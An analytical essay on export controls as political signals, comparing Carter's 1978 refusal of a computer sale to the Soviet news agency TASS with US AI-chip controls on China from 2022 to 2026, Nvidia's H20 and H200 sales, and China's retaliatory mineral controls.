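The political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguishes export controls that deny a rival a capability from those that express disapproval of its conduct. A control meant to deny a capability fails if the rival soon buys an equivalent product elsewhere, but one meant to express disapproval can still succeed, as long as the rival understands the objection and believes the sender cares about it.

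The government refused the TASS sale mainly to express disapproval. A week earlier, it had been expected to approve the sale with safeguards, and nothing about the machine had changed since. The Soviet Union also already had computers from the same series. Time reported in an article on an earlier refusal that Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline, had bought two Univac 1106s in 1975. Carter's decision also covered oil equipment, which has little to do with military communications.

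The timing alone is strong evidence of a political motive. Suppose a Soviet analyst starts out thinking a military motive and a political one equally likely. If the motive were military, the refusal might come in any week of a year-long review, so the chance of it falling in the week after the sentence would be about 2%. If the motive were political, the chance might be 50%. By Bayes' rule, the analyst would then put the probability of a political motive at about 96%. The numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that both motives played a part.

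The military worries were genuine, and the government did not need the trials as a pretext, though a suspicious reader in Moscow might have seen them as one. About a year earlier, it had openly refused to let Control Data, another Minnesota company, sell a $13 million Cyber 76 computer for weather research in Moscow. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an older Control Data model, the Cyber 74, to decipher intercepted codes and track Soviet submarines. Carter at first favoured the Cyber 76 sale, then changed his mind as Defense Department scientists became alarmed. US policy on selling computers to communist countries also already had a military basis. It included a presidential directive that barred exports of the know-how to make computers, and the White House official William Gorog sent a copy of that directive to the CIA.

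The military doubts probably made the TASS computer a convenient choice. Carter could refuse it through an existing licensing procedure, and officials who worried about Soviet communications had no reason to object.

### Trade as leverage

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and a group of hard-liners in Congress wanted more than a protest. They argued that the Soviet Union faced an energy shortage and increasingly depended on American technology, so threatening to withhold certain exports could win political concessions. Henry Kissinger had earlier tried to grant trade when the Soviet Union cooperated abroad and withhold it when it did not. Carter's administration also tied trade to how the Soviet government treated its own citizens.

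Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, supplied a theory for the approach, which he called "economic diplomacy". *Trade, Technology, and Leverage* (Huntington, Holzman and colleagues, 1978) divides US–Soviet relations into three periods. Until the mid-1960s the United States was the stronger power and the two sides competed intensely. A few years of détente, or relaxed tension, followed, during which the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear weapons. A new phase, unlike either of these, began in about 1973. Huntington concluded that the government should manage trade for political ends, because a complete embargo would leave it nothing more to withhold and unconditional trade would give the Soviet Union no reason to change its behaviour.

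Juanita Kreps, the commerce secretary, led the opposition, with support from the State Department and the Treasury. They argued that a trade ban would hurt American companies without softening Soviet policy on human rights, because American goods made up a small share of Soviet imports and other countries were eager to sell. Kreps told Time that the cases in which trade could serve this purpose were "very few and far between". (The Jewish Telegraphic Agency placed some of the anger that pushed Carter to act inside the Commerce Department, which is hard to reconcile with Kreps's position.)

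The two camps partly disagreed about what the refusal was for. Kreps's objections were strong if the aim was to free prisoners, but weaker if Carter only wanted to show that the trials had damaged relations. Brzezinski's argument depended on a much larger threat than refusing one computer. American non-farm exports to the Soviet Union were heading for about $400 million in 1978, down from $819 million in 1976, and the $6.8 million TASS sale was less than 2% of the 1978 figure.

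Dresser Industries, a Texas company, had a $144 million contract to build a Soviet factory for oil-drilling bits, worth about 21 times as much as the computer sale. The new oil controls let Carter threaten that deal. A Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, advised him to stop it because the factory would help the Soviet Union develop its oil without further Western support. On 6 September Carter let the deal proceed against the advice of Brzezinski and the Defense and Energy Departments, according to *Technology Transfers to Russia*, a column that opposed the sale.

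A Soviet observer would probably have learned more from the Dresser decision than from the refusal. It suggested that Carter would give up a small sale to make a point but not a large one to gain leverage. Even the loss of the small sale fell mostly on Sperry Rand, not on Carter.

### How Moscow answered

Izvestia, the Soviet government's newspaper, warned of "a road of confrontation". Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the use of trade "an old, rusty instrument of pressure and blackmail". Both newspapers treated the refusal as an attempt at coercion, while Carter described it as an expression of displeasure. The difference mattered for the prisoners because a government can quietly ease its treatment of dissidents after a foreign protest, but doing so after publicly complaining of blackmail looks like surrender.

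Time reported a growing suspicion that the pressure would lead to a harsher crackdown, because Soviet leaders would want to show that no one could bully them. This had happened in 1974, when Congress effectively denied the Soviet Union normal tariff rates for restricting emigration. The Soviet government then issued fewer exit visas to Jews.

State newspapers are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders privately believed, because the papers had good reason to call any American restriction blackmail, whatever its purpose. The Politburo record is better evidence, but it dates from almost four weeks before the refusal. It shows the leaders considering how to present the trial to Vance, and they went ahead with the trial anyway.

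The Soviet Union's later conduct gives little support to the leverage theory. The refusal came too late to affect the sentences, so it could only have influenced the prisoners' later treatment. Ginzburg left the Soviet Union in April 1979, when the two governments exchanged five dissidents for two convicted Soviet spies. Shcharansky remained in prison until another exchange in 1986. The Soviet Union received prisoners in return both times, which suggests that it wanted more than a computer in exchange for the dissidents.

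Soviet leaders also did not treat the refusal as a sign of general hostility that ruled out other business. Gromyko met Carter in September 1978, and the State Department's index lists trade and Dresser among the subjects of their talks. Brezhnev signed the SALT II arms-control treaty with Carter in June 1979. These dealings are consistent with the refusal being a limited protest, although both governments wanted the treaty enough to tolerate a good deal of friction.

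### CoCom and the French alternative

One senior American official asked Time whether anyone really expected the Soviet Union to free dissidents over a computer "that they could buy from the French". The remark shows that the official thought a substitute was available, but not that TASS bought one.

The United States coordinated its technology controls with its allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris that included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item needed the others' consent. Each government issued its own licences. Allen reported that CoCom routinely approved sales that the United States had approved, so the committee would not have been much of an obstacle for Sperry Univac.

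CoCom was also poorly suited to stopping a French replacement. It existed to restrict militarily useful goods and had no agreed policy of punishing the Soviet Union for political trials. The United States could have objected to a powerful French computer on military grounds, but its allies would have remembered that it had seemed ready to approve an American one until the verdict.

A French sale would have given TASS its network in time for the Olympics, so the American refusal would not have kept the technology from the Soviet Union. It would also have weakened the signal, even though Sperry would have lost just as much. Carter had told reporters that the leaders of six other Western democracies, whom he had just met in Bonn, shared his concern about the trials. If one of them then let a company from their country take the contract, Soviet leaders could reasonably conclude that the shared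 concern did not extend to giving up business. They would also have less reason to fear the next American threat. The United States faced the same dependence on other countries in the 2020s, when it restricted AI chips and needed them to restrict the machines that make the chips.

### After the invasion of Afghanistan

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Carter's response cost the United States far more than refusing the computer had. In January 1980 he cut grain sales and suspended licences for high technology. The United States then boycotted the Olympics for which TASS had wanted the computer. In 1978 Time had judged that a grain ban would hurt American farmers and cause a political storm. Carter now accepted that risk in an election year, which made his anger easier to believe than it had been when Sperry Rand bore most of the cost.

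The policy also moved closer to denial. CoCom's members agreed to stop granting exceptions for sales of listed goods to the Soviet Union, so allied companies could no longer replace American suppliers of those goods as easily. Grain was not on CoCom's lists, and Argentina sold the Soviet Union much of the grain that the United States withheld.

President Reagan ended the grain embargo in 1981 but kept controls on oil and gas equipment that went well beyond CoCom's. According to a policy paper from his administration, now in the Reagan Library, the only concrete effect of these extra controls had been to give West European suppliers a larger share of the Soviet market. The paper was written to argue for a change of policy and may overstate the point, but Kreps and her allies had predicted the same result in 1978.

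## The US chip controls of October 2022 and China's retaliation

CoCom closed in 1994, and the looser arrangement that replaced it gives no member a veto over another's exports. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, it therefore acted first and asked its allies to follow. US officials said they wanted to keep the chips from China's armed forces, while Chinese officials said the United States wanted to hold their country back.

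### What the rules restricted

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working together, so BIS looked at both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second, as Gregory Allen explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. BIS would normally refuse the licence, so the requirement was close to a ban. Chips for games consoles, which calculate quickly but work alone, stayed on sale. The rules also covered chips made abroad with US technology, so a foreign competitor could not simply replace Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips.

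BIS also restricted chipmaking machines. According to its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), US suppliers now needed a licence to serve Chinese factories making processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer), working memory at 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory with at least 128 layers. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Suppliers also needed a licence to send parts to Chinese companies trying to build chipmaking machines.

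The limits on "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, applied to work as well as goods. US persons needed a licence to help make advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, even if they supplied nothing American and could not tell what the chips were for. Chip factories rely on the machine makers' engineers for repairs and advice. The consultant Triolo reports in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, a critique of the policy, that US companies had to withdraw staff and so could no longer see much of what was happening in Chinese factories.

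Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with connections slow enough to stay under the 600-gigabyte limit. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so calculating speed alone could bring a chip under the controls, and both chips then needed a licence. BIS added a test of "performance density", which compares a chip's computing power with its size, so that buyers could not avoid the controls by combining many small chips. It also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

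A further revision on 2 December 2024 extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them working. BIS also claimed authority over more chipmaking machines built outside the United States and added 140 companies to the Entity List (CSIS, *Where the Chips Fall*).

### The military reason and Sullivan's larger lead

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It added that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces, made it hard to tell which goods would end up in weapons.

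Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but that for some of them he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". His examples were advanced logic and memory chips, though some later accounts, including *Where the Chips Fall*, apply the phrase to AI or to "force multiplier" technologies in general. He also called export controls "a new strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries, citing the measures against Russia.

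Sullivan also described the restrictions as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies, according to Readly's *Tighter export controls on computer chips escalate the U.S. rivalry with China* (2023), a Time magazine article. This approach is compatible with seeking the largest possible lead if the US seeks that lead only in chips. Triolo objects that officials treated computing, biotechnology and clean energy as matters of national security, which made the yard very large. Sullivan named those three fields as priorities for investment as well as protection, so his list does not show that he planned export controls on all of them.

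Most features of the rules make sense whether the aim was narrow or broad.

| Feature | If the aim was only military | If the aim was to hold back Chinese computing |
|---|---|---|
| Every buyer in China needs a licence | Military buyers can hide behind civilian ones | Civilian AI companies lose their best supplier |
| The rules cover machines and parts as well as chips | China could otherwise make the same chips for its army | China cannot build an independent industry |
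| Weaker chips stay on sale | They matter less for supercomputers | US companies keep their revenue and China stays behind |
| Foreign-owned factories in China get easier treatment | They are less likely to supply the army | Allies will accept the rules more readily |

US officials had tried a narrower policy. In 2015 they stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but shell companies kept buying them. Gregory Allen reports that the National University of Defense Technology later built new supercomputers with the banned processors. After that failure, even a government worried only about military use might well ban sales to all Chinese buyers, so the ban alone would raise a 50% suspicion of containment only to 53% in the earlier example.

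Sullivan's speech is stronger evidence. Suppose the probability that an official would give such a speech is 0.3 if the government wanted to hold China back and 0.1 if its concerns were only military. The two acts together then raise the probability that it wants to hold China back to about 77%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the speech.

Wanting the largest possible lead in chips is different from wanting to hold back a country's whole development. Gregory Allen notes that the United States chose a limited set of targets in China, whereas it had used technology controls on Russia to cause a recession. But the two aims could look much the same to Chinese leaders, because they expected AI to matter throughout the economy and US companies had designed more than 90% of the AI chips in Chinese data centres, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*.

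### How Americans and their allies read the rules

American supporters and critics largely agreed that the rules were broad. Gregory Allen, who supported them, wrote that the United States was now "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. The rules cut off even older equipment for the 14-nanometre factory of SMIC, China's leading maker of processors, and he inferred from this that the United States wanted to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* similarly concluded that the controls were meant to limit Chinese microelectronics "for the foreseeable future".

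*The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*, a critique from the Stimson Center, calls the rules the heart of a "tech-containment" strategy. Triolo points out that leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometre chips in 2022, so a limit at 14 or 16 nanometres covered technology the industry no longer considered advanced. He also cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, as saying that export controls were not designed to preserve US technological dominance.

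Later official statements gave the broad reading more support. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to a specification that "enables [China] to do AI", she would put it under export controls the next day. A year later she said the new rules would impair China's ability to "indigenize" advanced technologies that threatened US security, MeriTalk reported. National Law Review's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024) lists restricting a domestic Chinese chip industry as one of the rules' two objectives. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) still gave weapons and military AI as the reason. BIS had also written in 2022 that China's ability to make such chips domestically would harm US security. These statements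 show that officials wanted to stop China from making advanced chips, but not that their concern about military power was a pretext.

The United States needed Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate because their companies also make essential chipmaking machines. In March 2023 the Dutch government agreed to restrict exports of more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. Japan announced export controls on 23 types of equipment on 31 March. Neither government named China as the target, so both could cooperate without endorsing Sullivan's aim. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, instead spoke of a technological nation's duty to international peace.

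Cooperation by Japan and the Netherlands is weak evidence that they believed the military explanation, because they also had reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States. In December 2024 BIS exempted them from parts of its new equipment rules, and The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) predicted that both would announce related controls in exchange. Chinese observers could reasonably conclude that the United States had bargained for some of this support.

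### Protest and belief in Beijing

China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In December 2022, China filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization. In an opinion article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) attacked the "Cold War mentality" of US strategy and drew attention to Sullivan's speech. These statements show how China wanted to present the dispute, but as with the Soviet newspapers in 1978, they would probably have been much the same whatever Chinese leaders believed.

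President Xi Jinping's words to a domestic audience are somewhat better evidence. In March 2023 he told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He rarely criticised the United States by name so directly. However, state media published the remark, and Xi had an interest in blaming foreigners for China's economic difficulties. The scholar Wang Jisi and two colleagues wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that Chinese strategists expected competition, and even containment, to continue whoever Americans elected president, but these strategists do not decide policy.

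Chinese companies had acted on similar expectations before the rules appeared, buying far more chipmaking equipment than market demand could explain, according to Gregory Allen. The United States had already cut off much of the supply to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, in 2019 and 2020. If Chinese leaders were already fairly sure of containment, the 2022 rules would have confirmed their belief more than created it. But companies would also have stockpiled if they merely thought US supply was unreliable. There is also no public record of what Chinese leaders believed comparable to the Soviet Politburo record on Shcharansky.

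### From Micron to the truce

China responded cautiously at first and more forcefully from late 2024. It was also responding to tariffs and to export controls imposed by US allies, which makes the purpose of each measure harder to identify.

| Date | Chinese measure | What came shortly before | Most likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2023 | Operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying from Micron, a US memory maker | The October rules and Japan's equipment controls | Retaliation |
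| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports, from 1 August | Detailed Dutch rules on 30 June | Counter-signal |
| 15 August 2024 | Licences for antimony exports, from 15 September | No major new US chip rule | Planned policy |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on exporting all three minerals to the United States | New BIS rules on 2 December | Retaliation |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | New US tariffs on 2 April | Retaliation using a prepared policy |
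| 9 October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, including some goods made abroad | A wider US Entity List rule on 29 September | Retaliation and counter-signal |

The Chinese internet regulator opened its review of Micron on 31 March 2023, the day Japan announced its controls. It later said Micron's products posed serious security risks but published no technical evidence. South Korean and Chinese companies could supply much of the memory that Micron sold in China, so the decision did China little economic harm and gave only weak evidence that it would accept real losses in a longer dispute.

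China had far more leverage with gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use in radar and optical components, because it produced most of the world's supply. It required export licences but did not stop exports. The commerce ministry denied targeting any country, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, called the controls "just a start". Licensing let China show that it could cut off supply while keeping most of its sales, so the controls look more like a warning than an attempt to cause immediate harm.

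Of China's export controls, those on antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants, are the most likely to have been planned already. China's Export Control Law had been in force since December 2020, and the government had been adding materials to its control lists. The December 2024 export ban, by contrast, came one day after the new US rules and applied only to the United States. A few days later, China opened an investigation into an acquisition Nvidia had completed four years earlier. *Where the Chips Fall* describes these steps as a shift from "strategic restraint to active countermeasures".

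Triolo traces China's rare-earth licences of April 2025 to the chip controls, saying the system had been "in the making since 2022". But China introduced the licences two days after President Trump announced new tariffs. The commerce ministry may have been preparing the system since 2022 and introduced it that week because of the tariffs. In October China extended the controls to some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States controls foreign chips made with American technology. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

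American officials now had the same difficulty reading China's intentions. China said its export licences for magnets protected national security, and Triolo doubts it would ever approve magnets for US military use. All US missile guidance systems contain these magnets, so a purely military aim was plausible. But carmakers also needed them, so the licences gave China influence over carmakers too.

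Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the ownership rule for the same period. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. The April licensing system and the main US chip rules stayed in force. The United States gave up a month-old rule but kept the chip controls that China had protested since 2022, which suggests that it valued the chip controls more. Triolo thinks that China's demonstrated leverage will restrain US policy for a decade, though it did not prevent the November 2026 rule on rented chips, over which China again threatened retaliation.

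### Self-reliance before and after the controls

Critics often say the controls drove China to build its own chip industry. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains how this could happen. Chinese AI chips could not compete with Nvidia's, so their designers had few customers and too little revenue to improve them. A ban on Nvidia's best chips would give those designers more customers. Gregory Allen accepted this reasoning but argued that the United States had anticipated the problem by also restricting design software, factories and chipmaking machines.

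The Chinese government wanted self-reliance in chips long before the October 2022 rules. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government support for chips from 2014 to 2030. The achievement that most surprised Washington also built on work from before the rules. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, but the analysis firm TechInsights had found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in July 2022. SMIC made the phone processor by exposing each layer several times with older machines, a technique that TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, had already used.

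The controls probably changed Chinese companies' behaviour more than the Chinese government's aims. Before the rules, Nvidia made 95% of AI chip sales in China, by an estimate Gregory Allen cites, and its customers had little commercial reason to switch. Afterwards they had to consider Huawei's chips even if these were worse. The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025 while total chip investment fell slightly. This is consistent with the industry responding to the equipment controls, although the government might have shifted money towards equipment anyway.

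Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy group, told The Cipher Brief that this might be possible for older chips and packaging, but not for advanced AI processors.

### Chip output and the performance gap

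Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler administers the controls, so he had an interest in giving a low figure. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's. He put the total computing power of Huawei's 2025 output at about 5% of Nvidia's.

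Counting the Huawei chips in use would overstate what Chinese factories can make. According to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief, Huawei used shell companies to get about 2 million chiplets (small pieces of silicon that are combined into a larger processor) from TSMC. Each Huawei Ascend 910C uses two main chiplets, so that would be enough for about a million processors, five times Kessler's estimate of a year's output. Memory also limited Chinese production. *Where the Chips Fall* reported in late 2024 that Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory.

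The gap also depends on what the United States allows China to buy. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips at 16-bit calculations, a common type in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a performance limit that BIS set in October 2022 and never changed would be about seven times further behind Nvidia's best chip four years later. The government could therefore widen China's disadvantage without issuing another rule, or narrow it by changing the controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that proposed changes could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

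## Nvidia's H20 and H200: chips offered to China

The United States can narrow China's disadvantage in AI chips by letting Nvidia sell better chips there. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20, a weakened chip it had blocked in April, and in December President Trump approved the much faster H200. Chinese technology companies wanted both chips, but their government discouraged purchases of the H20 and kept most H200s out of the mainland.

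### What the two chips can do

Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so it needs chips that calculate quickly. Running a finished model for users, called inference, depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the tightened US rules. It severely cut the chip's calculating speed but gave it fast memory, which made the H20 poor for training large models but good for inference, according to *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the US research firm Rhodium Group.

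| Chip | 16-bit calculations (trillion a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 |

In July 2025, the H20 had about 7% of the computing speed of the B200, then Nvidia's leading chip, and was about a fifth as fast as Huawei's best. But it read its memory 25% faster than Huawei's chip, so Chinese companies that mainly wanted to run models had good reason to buy it. The H200 was a much larger concession. It had 44% of the B200's computing speed, which made it about 27% faster than Huawei's chip, and its speed was more than three times the limit in the October 2022 rule. By December 2025, Nvidia was also selling the B300, which has more memory than the B200 but is no faster at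 these calculations.

Estimates of the H200's improvement over the H20 vary with the workload. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) puts it at roughly six times, close to the ratio of the two chips' computing speeds. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* puts it at roughly twice, which may be more accurate for workloads limited by memory speed.

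Chip specifications also don't cover software. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which Rhodium Group describes as far easier to use and maintain than Huawei's equivalent, CANN.

### The ban that became a bargaining chip

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or anything of equal performance. The government was concerned that the Chinese military would use the chips to develop AI, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. Also on 9 April, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, shortly after China introduced rare-earth licences. Rhodium Group noted in July that no public rule had followed the letter. The government had therefore made no formal public commitment that would be awkward to break.

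Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later the company announced that officials had assured it of licences. The administration's explanations for the change were hard to reconcile. Some officials now said they had always intended the April ban as a bargaining chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested the United States had lifted it in return for rare-earth magnets. But Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had told the Senate after trade talks in London that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

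In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The payment did not make the chips less useful to an army, so it gave Chinese observers a reason to doubt the military explanation for the April ban. The US concern may still have been sincere, because a government can believe that a sale carries some risk and accept it for enough money.

Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, which aim to hold back China's chip industry, from "transactional" ones, which a government imposes to trade them away. It counts the restrictions on chipmaking machines as foundational, and the broad restriction on chip-design software, which the United States imposed and withdrew during the 2025 trade talks, as transactional. In April a Chinese official could reasonably have seen the H20 ban as foundational, but by July US officials were treating it as transactional.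 If a government gives security reasons for both kinds of control, a rival learns little when it gives them again.

### Lutnick's remark and the backdoor inquiry

On 15 July Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC. He said the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chip, but "the fourth one down, we want to keep China using it". He said the aim was to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack".

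This was the dependence reading, stated by the seller. The more programs a company writes for CUDA, the more it would have to adapt before it could switch to Huawei. Meanwhile, Huawei loses customers. The United States could later threaten to cut off a buyer that had no good alternative.

The remark was unlikely whatever the aim, since a government that wanted such dependence would usually keep quiet about it, but it was more likely if dependence was the aim. Suppose the probability of an official saying this was 0.2 if the government sought dependence, and 0.05 if it had another motive and he only wanted to calm American critics of the sale. The remark would then raise a 50% probability that dependence was the aim to 80%. If the second probability were 0.1, the increase would be only to 67%.

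Within a week, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the H20, according to Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. The industry ministry repeated the message privately. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then asked companies to stop buying any Nvidia chips. Wu and Olcott (2025) reported in *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips* that regulators wanted companies to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. The guidance most strongly discouraged using the H20 for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

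The claim that Lutnick's words caused this response comes from an August 2025 Financial Times report, whose unnamed sources said senior Chinese officials had found the remark "insulting". Notebookcheck, Engadget and Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025) all repeat that report, so they are not independent evidence. The claim is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* connects the word "addicted" with the Opium Wars, after which China lost Hong Kong. But the most specific quotation, from a person close to the regulators, supports only a weaker claim, that the speech gave a coalition that already favoured Chinese chips "one more reason to intensify its efforts".

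The timing doesn't establish that Lutnick's remark caused the Chinese response, either. He spoke the day after Nvidia announced that sales would resume. Chinese regulators had no H20 orders to discourage while the US ban lasted, so they would have acted in the same weeks even without the interview. The planning agency had also introduced energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that technically barred companies from installing the H20. After the April ban, companies had tested chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitor Cambricon and found them more usable for inference than expected. The remark probably made the response faster and harsher, but policy was already moving toward discouraging H20 purchases.

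On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues". It suspected that the chips contained backdoors, or hidden functions, that could report their location or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied this. In *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*, Miller found the inquiry surprising because the American reversal had looked like a straightforward win for China.

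The suspicion had some basis in American politics. Members of Congress were promoting the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers verify, by tracking technology or inspection, that each exported chip stayed where its licence allowed. Nvidia later developed software that can show which country some of its chips are in, though it says the software cannot disable them. A Chinese regulator might therefore have been genuinely worried, but the inquiry was also a convenient way to slow sales without admitting to protectionism. The same regulator had cited security when it acted against Micron in 2023.

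According to Fudzilla's account of the Financial Times report, China's commerce and foreign ministries were friendlier to Nvidia than other parts of the government because they wanted to show goodwill during the trade talks. The guidance was informal, which left room to relax it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the missing orders. Huang put the potential Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

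### The H200 offer

In December 2025, several weeks after the truce with President Xi, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. BIS formalised the decision in January 2026, replacing its usual refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, including one made by Nvidia's competitor AMD.

To sell the chips to China, exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers had to be screened, and sellers had to disclose who would use the chips remotely. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, also had to pass through an American testing laboratory so that the government could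 collect the 25% as an import tariff.

The published rule was a firmer commitment than the April 2025 letter, but it only required the United States to consider each application, so a Chinese company planning a data centre could not count on getting the next licence.

Chinese companies still ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian summary of Reuters reporting. Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 per chip. The Chinese government held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with every H200. Officials also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and for what, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By February there were reports of a "70:30"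 ratio for purchases and of warnings to buy foreign chips only when strictly necessary.

The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). But by May Nvidia had exported no H200s to China because the Chinese government had not permitted it. That month China also banned the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. The ban came just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's visit to Beijing at the last minute. Semafor interpreted the ban as a sign that China was determined to produce advanced chips at home.

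On 14 July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The United States had meanwhile licensed more buyers, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). US permission was therefore no longer the main obstacle to shipments.

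### A stockpile in Hong Kong

China loosened its restrictions slightly that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that the companies' US licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 chips each, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Many were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

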